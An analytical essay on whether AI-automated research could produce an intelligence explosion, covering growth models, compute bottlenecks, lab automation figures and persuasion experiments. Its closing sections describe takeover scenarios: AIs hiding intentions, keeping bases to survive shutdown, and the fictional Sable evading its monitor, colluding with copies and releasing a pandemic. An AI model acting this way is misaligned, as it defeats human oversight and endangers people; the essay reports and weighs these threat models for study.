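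This conclusion depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. If efficiency has been rising tenfold a year, the highest estimate listed, then each doubling of research effort has produced about two doublings of efficiency. The threshold would then fall to about 7% per point, and a true fourfold gain in productivity would exceed it. However, technical workers surveyed by METR reported smaller gains. They said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which is only 2–4% per point over the same range and below even the lower threshold.

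Their assumption about research effort also makes an explosion less likely than Ho and Whitfill's estimates do. If doubling both researchers and computing produces only one doubling of efficiency, doubling researchers alone should produce less than one, and r would be below 1. With the tenfold figure, r could again be above 1. The two groups therefore disagree little about the evidence, which is compatible with either answer.

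AI might also speed up only some parts of the research, which would produce a brief spurt of progress. Suppose half the cost of training a model goes on a process that AI is good at improving, and half on one that it cannot improve. Even if AI reduced the first half to nothing, overall efficiency would only double. An observer might mistake the acceleration during the spurt for the start of an intelligence explosion.

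### Generation time

In the worked example, efficiency becomes infinite after 31 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. The usual view is that the formula fits until some limit takes over. Ord proposes a correction for the period before that limit, because he thinks the standard equation gives a misleading picture of how the loop runs.

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain in efficiency immediately helped with research. Real improvements come in rounds. A company designs a better system, trains it, tests it and only then uses it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He compares the process to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length.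 Those steps are too short to notice, but a round of AI research can last months.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, such as a week, efficiency cannot become infinite by a fixed date. Only a finite number of rounds fit into the time available, and each adds a finite amount, however large.

The curve becomes vertical only if the time each generation takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If generations take 1 year, then ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time grows without limit and the curve never becomes vertical. When generations do shorten fast enough, each needs to add only the same small amount as the last, so an infinite rise depends almost entirely on how quickly they shorten.

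In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described one way AI research could feed on itself. In his example, computers are doubling in speed every two years when AI takes over the work of improving them. The first doubling after that still takes two years, but the AI researchers then run on computers that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The speed becomes infinite after four years. In practice, the doublings could not keep getting faster, because companies could not build new chip factories in a few days.

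The worked example changes a great deal if the company can only upgrade its AI researchers every three months, which Chan and colleagues give as the length of some current training runs. Suppose that research starts at the same pace as before, and that the AI does not improve during a round:

| Months since the start | Rise in efficiency with continuous improvement | Rise in efficiency with three-month rounds |
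|---|---|---|
| 15 | 28-fold | 10-fold |
| 30 | 48 million-fold | 300-fold |
| 45 | Already infinite | 130,000-fold |

Efficiency still rises faster than exponentially, growing by about half in the first round and more than doubling in the tenth. But the 100,000-fold gain that took 28 months now takes nearly 45. This delay of more than a year could give rivals time to respond, although a company that began at the start of the decade would still have more than six years left.

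In the continuous model, growth is rarely faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. The standard equation has a power of A on the right-hand side, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity. Ord shows that other equations allow faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite. For example, if efficiency increases at a rate proportional to A log A, it eventually exceeds every exponential but is finite at every date. When improvements come in rounds, a strong feedback loop normally produces this kind of growth.

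People therefore could not tell from growth rates alone that a vertical rise was coming. Suppose some measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, growth would speed up forever without becoming infinite. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

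Ord expects the generation time to have a minimum, though the minimum may vary with the kind of improvement. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but such changes probably soon stop helping if the model itself stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several stages. Progress would speed up while AI was shortening the generation time, continue at a high but steady exponential rate once that time reached its minimum, and finally level off as improvements ran out.

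Even so, the loop could be fast and dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. A company or an AI could become far stronger through self-improvement without an infinite rise in ability if it completed enough rounds, and ten years is long enough for 40 rounds of three months each.

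### More researchers or better ones

Ord's other correction is about what the equation measures. When A stands for efficiency, a rise in A means the same chips can run more AI researchers, or run them faster, but it does not make the researchers more intelligent. Ord says the model therefore describes a "labour explosion", and that an intelligence explosion still needs its own model.

This leaves a gap in the argument that a weakly superhuman AI would soon become strongly superhuman. A 100,000-fold rise in efficiency would give a company 100,000 times as many AI researchers, but they would be no better than the ones it already had. The larger workforce might be strongly superhuman as a group on work that researchers can divide among themselves. But adding copies might achieve little on a problem that requires an insight beyond any of them, just as Vinge doubted that running a dog's mind faster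 would produce human insight.

Ord considers the model a lower bound on what might happen, because the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would do so whenever that helped more than improving efficiency. Chan and colleagues try to include this possibility. If A measures training efficiency, a company with a fixed stock of chips can use each improvement to train a more capable AI. They assume that the effective number of researchers then rises in proportion to A, as it would if the company ran more copies, though they concede that this is questionable. One brilliant researcher may achieve what no number of mediocre ones could, so greater ability could speed up the loop more than they assume. But the loop could also be slower than they assume, if each gain in ability needs far more computing than the last.

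To model a rise in intelligence directly, researchers would need numbers for it, and even an agreed ranking of AIs would not provide them. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose strength researchers usually report in Elo points. If a program gains the same number of points every year, it is correct to say either that its Elo rating rises steadily or that its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The models use efficiency largely because "twice as efficient" has a clear meaning for software, while "twice as intelligent" does not.

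A measure of AI ability can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time an AI works on a routine task before making a mistake becomes infinite if the AI stops making mistakes, even if it gets no better at anything else. Ord thinks METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. An AI could reach an infinite horizon by being perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, while still lacking creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

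Cunningham and colleagues build this difference into their model by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that people pay for across the economy. The loop depends only on the narrow abilities. Improvements to algorithms are often easy to check, so an AI could become strongly superhuman at making software more efficient while remaining only weakly superhuman, or worse, at running a business or planning a military campaign. It might still acquire the missing abilities indirectly. If the AI discovered how models could learn from very few examples and keep learning after release, its owner could use the discovery to improve performance in fields where practice is slow and expensive.

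## Bottlenecks and what the laboratories measure

In the growth equation, research depends only on researchers, whether people or AIs. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments, training data, and a lot of time to wait for results. If any of these runs short, a company might make little more progress with a million AI researchers than it does today.

### Compute for experiments

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week. It then adds 99,000 AI researchers but no more chips for experiments. The AIs might make up for this by choosing better experiments or by learning as much from smaller ones. But if every idea needs a full-sized test, the company can still test only 100 ideas a week, and most of its researchers will have to wait to test theirs.

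Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to describe how well one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which companies change their ratio of compute to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. A standard formula uses it to predict research effort:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is the compute for experiments, L is the labour, and γ (gamma) sets how much compute counts. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ). If γ is ½ and compute stays fixed, extra labour has these effects:

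| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | Just under 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

When σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. At σ = 0.5, effort stays below double its starting level no matter how many researchers are added. An intelligence explosion on fixed compute would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If they did, human researchers could set off the explosion without help from AI.

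*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their research costs. This is what happens when compute can readily replace labour. The paper's estimate is 2.58, in the top row of the table.

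They then counted how many near-frontier experiments each company could afford, because a test on a small model may reveal little about a very large one. This number is the company's research compute divided by the compute it used for training. Frontier models were growing so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Wages still fell as a share of costs, which means the companies kept paying for experiments as they became more expensive. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case in the bottom row of the table.

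So the same data imply that extra researchers hardly help if useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, and that they help enormously if not. If experiments do have to grow, more efficient software doesn't solve the problem, because it lets each chip do more in the experiments but also in training the frontier model they have to resemble.

The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. The two figures are far apart, though they may define research differently. A constant error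 would not matter, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate could be badly wrong. Using a fixed ratio in that estimate implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

Chan and colleagues argue from a thought experiment that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast, so having ten times as many might speed it up a great deal. But a large loss from having fewer researchers does not imply a large gain from having more. With σ at 0.5, a tenth of the labour would reduce research effort to 18% of its present level, while ten times the labour would less than double it.

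A better reason for optimism is that researchers may learn to get more from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this skill affects whether an explosion occurs only if it keeps improving. A fixed ability to extrapolate, even from experiments a thousandth of the full size, makes no difference. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and that further research might improve the methods. An AI with better judgement than the best human researchers would have a good chance of finding such methods, though nobody has shown that it could keep finding them.

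Compute could also limit what better software achieves. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which an AI's capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of its algorithms and T its training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until the company has more chips. Software progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, which is some evidence for a milder version of this limit. But developers have been expecting more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that would suit a fixed supply.

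Fixed compute is a fair assumption for an explosion that lasts a few months, but a poor one over a decade. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which would make it 36 times larger after three years. That rate may not last. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects.

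AI companies could settle much of this dispute themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then comparing their results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Tasks that resist automation

Another weakness of the growth equation is that it treats research labour as a single quantity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that, if this were right, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and assumes instead that research consists of many different tasks, some of which AI cannot do at all.

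AI can then improve by becoming able to do a larger share of the tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, or by doing more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already does, which he calls efficiency. If only efficiency rises, the tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and the company has unlimited compute to run it, research can go at most (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times as fast as it would with people alone. Here σ measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another, and Tadepalli's main value for it is 0.61.

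| Share of tasks AI can do | Most that research can speed up, with σ at 0.61 | With σ at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.2 times | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 5.9 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 62 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 370 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 130,000 times | 100 times |

Greater capability cannot sustain an intelligence explosion by itself. If the AI learns to do more kinds of task but the number of chips is fixed, the company has to spread the same computing power over more work. Running more AI researchers on those chips requires efficiency gains.

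Each kind of progress therefore has its own return to research effort, and progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1. To estimate the return for capability, Tadepalli used the 96 tasks on which METR measures time horizons. He assumed that an AI can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. Given the distribution of task lengths, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that people still do. After removing the part of the horizon's growth that came from larger training runs, he got a return of 3.45 for capability. The return for efficiency was only 1.07.

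Both ranges of uncertainty include values below 1. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, efficiency alone improved too slowly. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest improvement did.

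The capability figure looks too optimistic, because a research task can be hard for reasons other than its length. METR's tasks involve software and research work that a person can finish and an evaluator can score. Choosing which problem to work on may take a good researcher only an afternoon, but an AI could still be bad at it long after its time horizon passes a week. Tadepalli also counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so his simulations leave out any shortage of compute for experiments or training.

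Even if AI never learned to do the last tenth of research tasks, research could in principle go at least ten times as fast. The share of tasks left for people should also be much smaller when the ten years begin than it is today. That share might be mostly physical work and decisions that a company or government insists people make.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy. In the model, progress in one field helps research in others, as when better software helps engineers design better chips, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Hard-to-automate tasks did not prevent this as long as automation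 advanced quickly enough.

Six years would fit within the decade, but Ord's doubts about infinite growth also apply to this result. The simulation also assumes that software research is already fully automated. Its more useful result is that a little automation elsewhere can greatly strengthen the feedback. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much they will slow research, so we can only guess whether automation will be fast enough.

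### Waiting for training runs

Adding researchers cannot make a training run finish sooner if the chips are already busy. The largest runs can take three months or more, and any improvement that requires a new model has to wait for that model's training run to finish.

Chan and colleagues mention two ways around this. A company can keep improving the same model after its initial training, or it can use more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability sooner. If training became four times as efficient, a three-month run would take a little over three weeks, but it would only reproduce the old model. To get a better one, the company would have to use some of the saving for further training, so it would always be trading speed against ability. Nobody has direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

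### Running out of data

Developers have trained language models mostly on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have also relied on experts to show models how to do difficult tasks. This method becomes less useful as AI overtakes the experts, and a weakly superhuman AI would already be better than them at most of what they could demonstrate.

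The alternative is for AI to learn from its own attempts. In mathematics and programming, a model can try a problem thousands of times, and a computer can check which attempts succeeded. Genewein and colleagues think training on such self-generated data could overcome the shortage fairly smoothly. AI research suits this method well, because an AI can change training code, run it and see whether it runs faster.

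Data may matter more than the growth equation implies. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's 2025 argument that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Some of these gains happen only once, such as those from filtering low-quality pages out of web data. Gains from designing better practice problems for models could continue for much longer, and AI could do a growing share of that work.

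The shortage is worse in fields where results arrive slowly. In biology, testing an AI's design may require waiting for cells to grow. Such shortages could widen the gap between an AI's narrow research skills and its broader abilities.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

No outsider can see directly how much research AI does inside these companies. Most of the available figures come from the companies themselves:

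| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, early 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code each Anthropic engineer merged per day | 2024 level | About 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
| How often Claude's research decisions beat those of human researchers | 50%, models released in 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
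| Share of OpenAI's research compute that goes on running AI to write code | Not published | 100 times as large, after six months of growth to July 2026 |

"Merged" code is code the company has accepted into its working software. Claude's share of merged code and the eightfold rise in code per engineer are both poor measures of research progress, because a short change by an experienced researcher can matter more than thousands of routine lines. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces so much code that the time people need to review it has become the bottleneck.

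Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which produced the 26% figure, comes closer to measuring research. Tadepalli describes how the company divided its work on models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it does that work with only high-level human supervision. Weighting by staff time prevents large amounts of trivial code from inflating the score.

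Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks in the index and hasn't published the tasks or their ratings, so nobody outside can check them. A threshold can also exaggerate the speed of change. If Claude went from needing help every hour to needing it once a day across many categories, all of them might cross the threshold within a few months, even though its ability had improved steadily. The rise from under 1% to 26% is strong evidence that people now delegate much more of the work, but much weaker evidence about how fast Claude's underlying ability improved.

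OpenAI's figure measures computing use. The share must have started at 1% or less to have grown 100-fold. Researchers are unlikely to have devoted that much scarce computing to something they found useless, but the figure doesn't show what the company gained from it.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which would need far less direction, by March 2028.

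Staff surveys are another source of evidence, including the one in which Anthropic's researchers reported the fourfold productivity gain. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, warned that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are difficult to get. It also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

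### Checks from outside

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested whether AI could handle a research question from start to finish. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 received questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

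Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and the original authors might have favoured their own approach. Chan and colleagues describe an earlier automated system that did better. It generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though at a workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference. The results of Kirgis and colleagues still fit the wider pattern. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but do badly on complex debugging. An optimisation problem comes with a score, so the AI can tell whether it is improving, but nobody can give it such a score for whether a research question is worth asking.

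Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loop as a whole is still below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which is a gain of about 15% in research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That estimate relies on the Anthropic survey, but their figures also allow a rough check without surveys. They cite older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running a weaker one for longer, which implies that an AI one point better is worth about as much as 16% to 35% more AI labour. The effect on total research effort depends on how much of its research budget a company spends on running AI. If it spends a fifth, each point adds about 3% to 6%. To reach 15%, it would have to spend at least half its budget this way, or nearly all of it if the 16% figure is right. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably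 still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

This check assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently, and the older research used much weaker models. If software efficiency has been rising tenfold a year, the required share of the budget falls to between a quarter and a half. Even so, the calculation suggests watching OpenAI's spending on AI that writes code. That spending could not keep growing 100-fold every six months, but AI could become the largest item in the research budget even if it grew more slowly.

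The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no sign so far that automating research has accelerated AI progress. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 167 for Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. That change came before AI wrote more than a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so the automation of research is unlikely to have caused it. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Between GPT-5 and Astra, the best score rose by about 16 points a year, close to the same trend.

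Anthropic's own finding agrees with this. The company has seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress caused by AI.

### Why so much automation has produced so little acceleration

In a hypothetical ten-week research project, researchers spend two weeks deciding what to try and interpreting the results, three writing code, one reviewing it, and four waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project still takes more than seven weeks, so research goes only about 1.4 times as fast. If the AI's code also takes twice as long to review, the speed-up falls to about 1.2 times. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to describe how the parts of a process that are not sped up limit the overall gain.

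Tadepalli's formula gives a similar result for research as a whole. If AI did 26% of the tasks without help and people did the rest, research could go at most 1.35 to 2.2 times as fast, even with unlimited compute to run the AI. The real gain should be smaller, because Claude still needs supervision for the work it leads and Anthropic's compute is limited. We would therefore expect an AI to lead a quarter of the work without causing a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

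The same formula suggests that today's small speed-up is a poor guide to the future. With 80% of tasks automated, the ceiling would be between 5 and 62 times the human pace. Automating the first half of the tasks might barely change the speed of research, while automating the last few might change it enormously, unless compute for experiments became the limit instead.

AI may also be helping to keep progress steady. Ideas get harder to find, and companies have sustained the trend partly by each year doubling or tripling their staff and using four or five times as much compute for their largest training runs. If the added staff or compute had started to contribute less, AI could have made up the difference without changing the index. A steady index therefore doesn't show that AI's help has been worthless.

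An acceleration would also take time to appear. The models released in September 2026 came largely from research done in the preceding months, when Claude led much less of Anthropic's work than it did by August. The index would also change only slightly at first. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, higher spending and better software together increase effective compute about 11-fold a year, with software contributing a factor of three. At 4.5 points per doubling, that should add about 16 points a year, close to the actual trend. If AI doubled the pace of software progress, raising efficiency ninefold a year, the index would gain about 23 points a year. After three months it would be less than two points above its old path. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so at first an acceleration of that size would be hard to tell apart from one unusually good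 release.

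## Gaining power through numbers, speed and coordination

Even if automating research never set off an intelligence explosion, the owner of a weakly superhuman AI could run a great many copies of it. Whether that could bring a decisive advantage would depend on how many copies there were, how fast they worked and whether they acted together.

### How many copies could run

In 2022 Karnofsky imagined that around 2036 somebody would build an AI able to do whatever a person can do from a computer. He took his costs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing such an AI would need. Training it would take far more than running it, just as Microsoft spent far more on developing Windows than anyone spends on running a copy at home. Karnofsky divided one amount by the other:

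copies = computing used for training ÷ computing needed to run one copy for a year

Karnofsky reached his figure of several hundred million copies in this way. Cold Takes compares it with other groups: it is over 1,000 times the workforces of Intel and Google, over 100 times the American armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thought the number might soon grow to billions, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on each chip.

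Later estimates start from the computing that companies have. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) compares the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's models produce in a day with the number a person thinks through in a working day. OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make the models equal to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work on METR's software tasks, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

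Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million people.

Chan and colleagues reached their estimate of at least millions of AI researchers with a similar calculation. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so OpenAI could do 20 million days of research every day. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

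These estimates hold only if an expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, but a weakly superhuman AI might have to think for much longer or repeat failed work. If it used 100 times as many tokens, the middle estimate would fall from 20 million to 200,000 researchers. That is still far more than a leading AI company employs, although the company would have to take the computing power away from paying customers.

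Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 7 million workers in late 2025 would become 300 million in the first half of 2028. That is close to Karnofsky's figure, but about eight years earlier than he assumed. The projection holds only if OpenAI grows as fast as everyone else and newer models cost no more to run. *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch AI's summary page, reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. A company could use that saving to run more copies of the same model, but it would get fewer copies if it switched to a better, more expensive one.

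A huge AI workforce would not necessarily earn huge sums. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the AI industry's new computing capacity could support more agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be work for them. Karnofsky expected each AI to be about as skilled as highly paid scientists, engineers and financial traders. But if hundreds of millions of new traders entered the markets, they would mostly take profits from one another.

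### How speed would help

Up to a point, a company can use the same computing power to run many slow copies of an AI or fewer fast ones. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expected the hardware used to train a powerful model to be able to run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed.

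Those AIs would be far more than mildly superhuman, but speed would help a weaker AI too. If an AI thought 50 times as fast as a person and a government took a week to respond to one of its moves, the AI would have the equivalent of nearly a year to plan the next one.

As in AI research, speed matters less when the AI has to wait. If a negotiation takes ten days, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for replies, the same AI would still need just over five days.

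### From numbers to power

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it. He discusses their motives in other essays. In his main scenario, companies use AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, and over time they involve it in high-level decisions and perhaps let it operate robots and weapons. Most of the AIs behave well while they wait for an opportunity, as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail.

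The obvious defence is to switch off the servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need a base of their own, perhaps on property that human allies held for them, where they could keep running after people turned against them. He suggests that a fairly small site could house a huge population of AIs.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that hiding a base would be hard with today's technology. Running 7 million digital workers took the equivalent of about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so even 100,000 workers would need about 7,000 chips, plus electricity and maintenance. But if costs kept falling 13-fold a year, about 40 chips could do the same work after two years. That would make a base much easier to hide, if the AIs were no better than today's.

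Karnofsky expects people to see warning signs but doubts they would act on them in time. He points out that civil wars also have warning signs, yet people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a more dramatic takeover in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their fictional AI, Sable, becomes much cleverer when it runs on more chips at once. Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten describes how its abilities and resources change:

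| Stage | What Sable can do | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer tests it on hard mathematics, using all the company's chips | Plan in ways that the AI monitoring it does not notice | Nothing of its own |
| The developer releases a weaker version | Cooperate in secret with other copies | Many scattered copies |
| A large, unmonitored copy starts directing the rest | Hold back rival companies and influence its own developer | Money, computing, laboratories and human helpers |
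| It secretly starts a pandemic, then helps people to fight it | Keep finding new treatments | Far more computing, and jobs across the economy |
| It improves itself | Outperform humanity by a huge margin | Enough machines to do without people |

Sable puts off full self-improvement because it isn't sure that a smarter version would share its aims. It also avoids killing everyone early on because it needs people to maintain its data centres. It therefore takes the direct route for most of the story and switches to self-improvement only at the end.

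Even before that, Sable may be more than mildly superhuman, since it designs a disease and its treatments while hiding from everyone. AI in Context, which made a video of the story, points out in its notes on the changes that Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable several abilities that today's best models lack but could plausibly have within a few years. One is reasoning in raw numbers instead of words, which would make its plans harder for people to read.

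Alexander finds the sudden boost from extra chips unconvincing. He doesn't think any such technique exists, and the boost turns a world where competing AIs improve over years into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. He also considers the secret plots unnecessary, because he expects companies to hand much of the economy to AI for ordinary business reasons.

Clara Collier writes in her review *More Was Possible* (2025) that the book depends on a fast takeoff but gives the idea only two sentences in its introduction. She argues that people will have more than one chance to get it right if AI progress is continuous. She also objects to the assumption that other systems could not monitor or counter the AI. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not need a fast takeoff, and Collier disagreed.

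Collier's objection is serious for this story because Sable benefits from having no rival that could find and stop it. Alexander's objection is less reassuring, because if companies are going to give AI control of the economy anyway, an AI could gain power with much less skill than Sable needs.

### How well AI persuades people

Sable and the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario both rely on human helpers. The best evidence on whether AI could win people over comes from experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

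In the first experiment, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. An AI or a person then tried to persuade them in a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participant rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The second experiment repeated this with debaters who had practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place.

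| Human persuaders | Extra agreement they produced, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours preparing for the first experiment, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Yet none of the human persuaders had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

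Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies about as short and slow as the debaters', it did no better than the coached debaters. This is close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity, an advantage of speed alone.

In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to the charity Save the Children. This is stronger evidence than a change in a rating because donating costs people money.

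Persuading people to donate to charity is very different from persuading them to help someone seize power. An army officer deciding whether to obey an illegal order would have much more to lose than a donor, and could ask colleagues for advice. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The donation experiment does not refute this prediction, because people who give to a children's charity are usually glad to help.

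### Intelligence, power and human cooperation

Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful, because they have better tools and more knowledge. On this view, a clever AI could remain weak if people gave it little money, equipment or authority.

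This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence alone would be enough, but Karnofsky's argument is already about resources. He expects people to give AI resources because doing so is profitable. The disagreement is therefore about how much people would hand over within ten years, and whether they could take it back. Epoch AI has found that one in five American workers now delegates tasks to AI instead of to other people. Most of this delegation is easy to reverse, but reversing it becomes harder once the people who used to do the work have left.

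Readers of Astral Codex Ten debated a simpler version of the objection, that if intelligence brought power, the cleverest people would already be in charge. One replied that political skill is itself an ability AI could learn. Another doubted this because an AI could practise manipulating people only as fast as it could try things out on them. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, so an AI might get plenty of practice.

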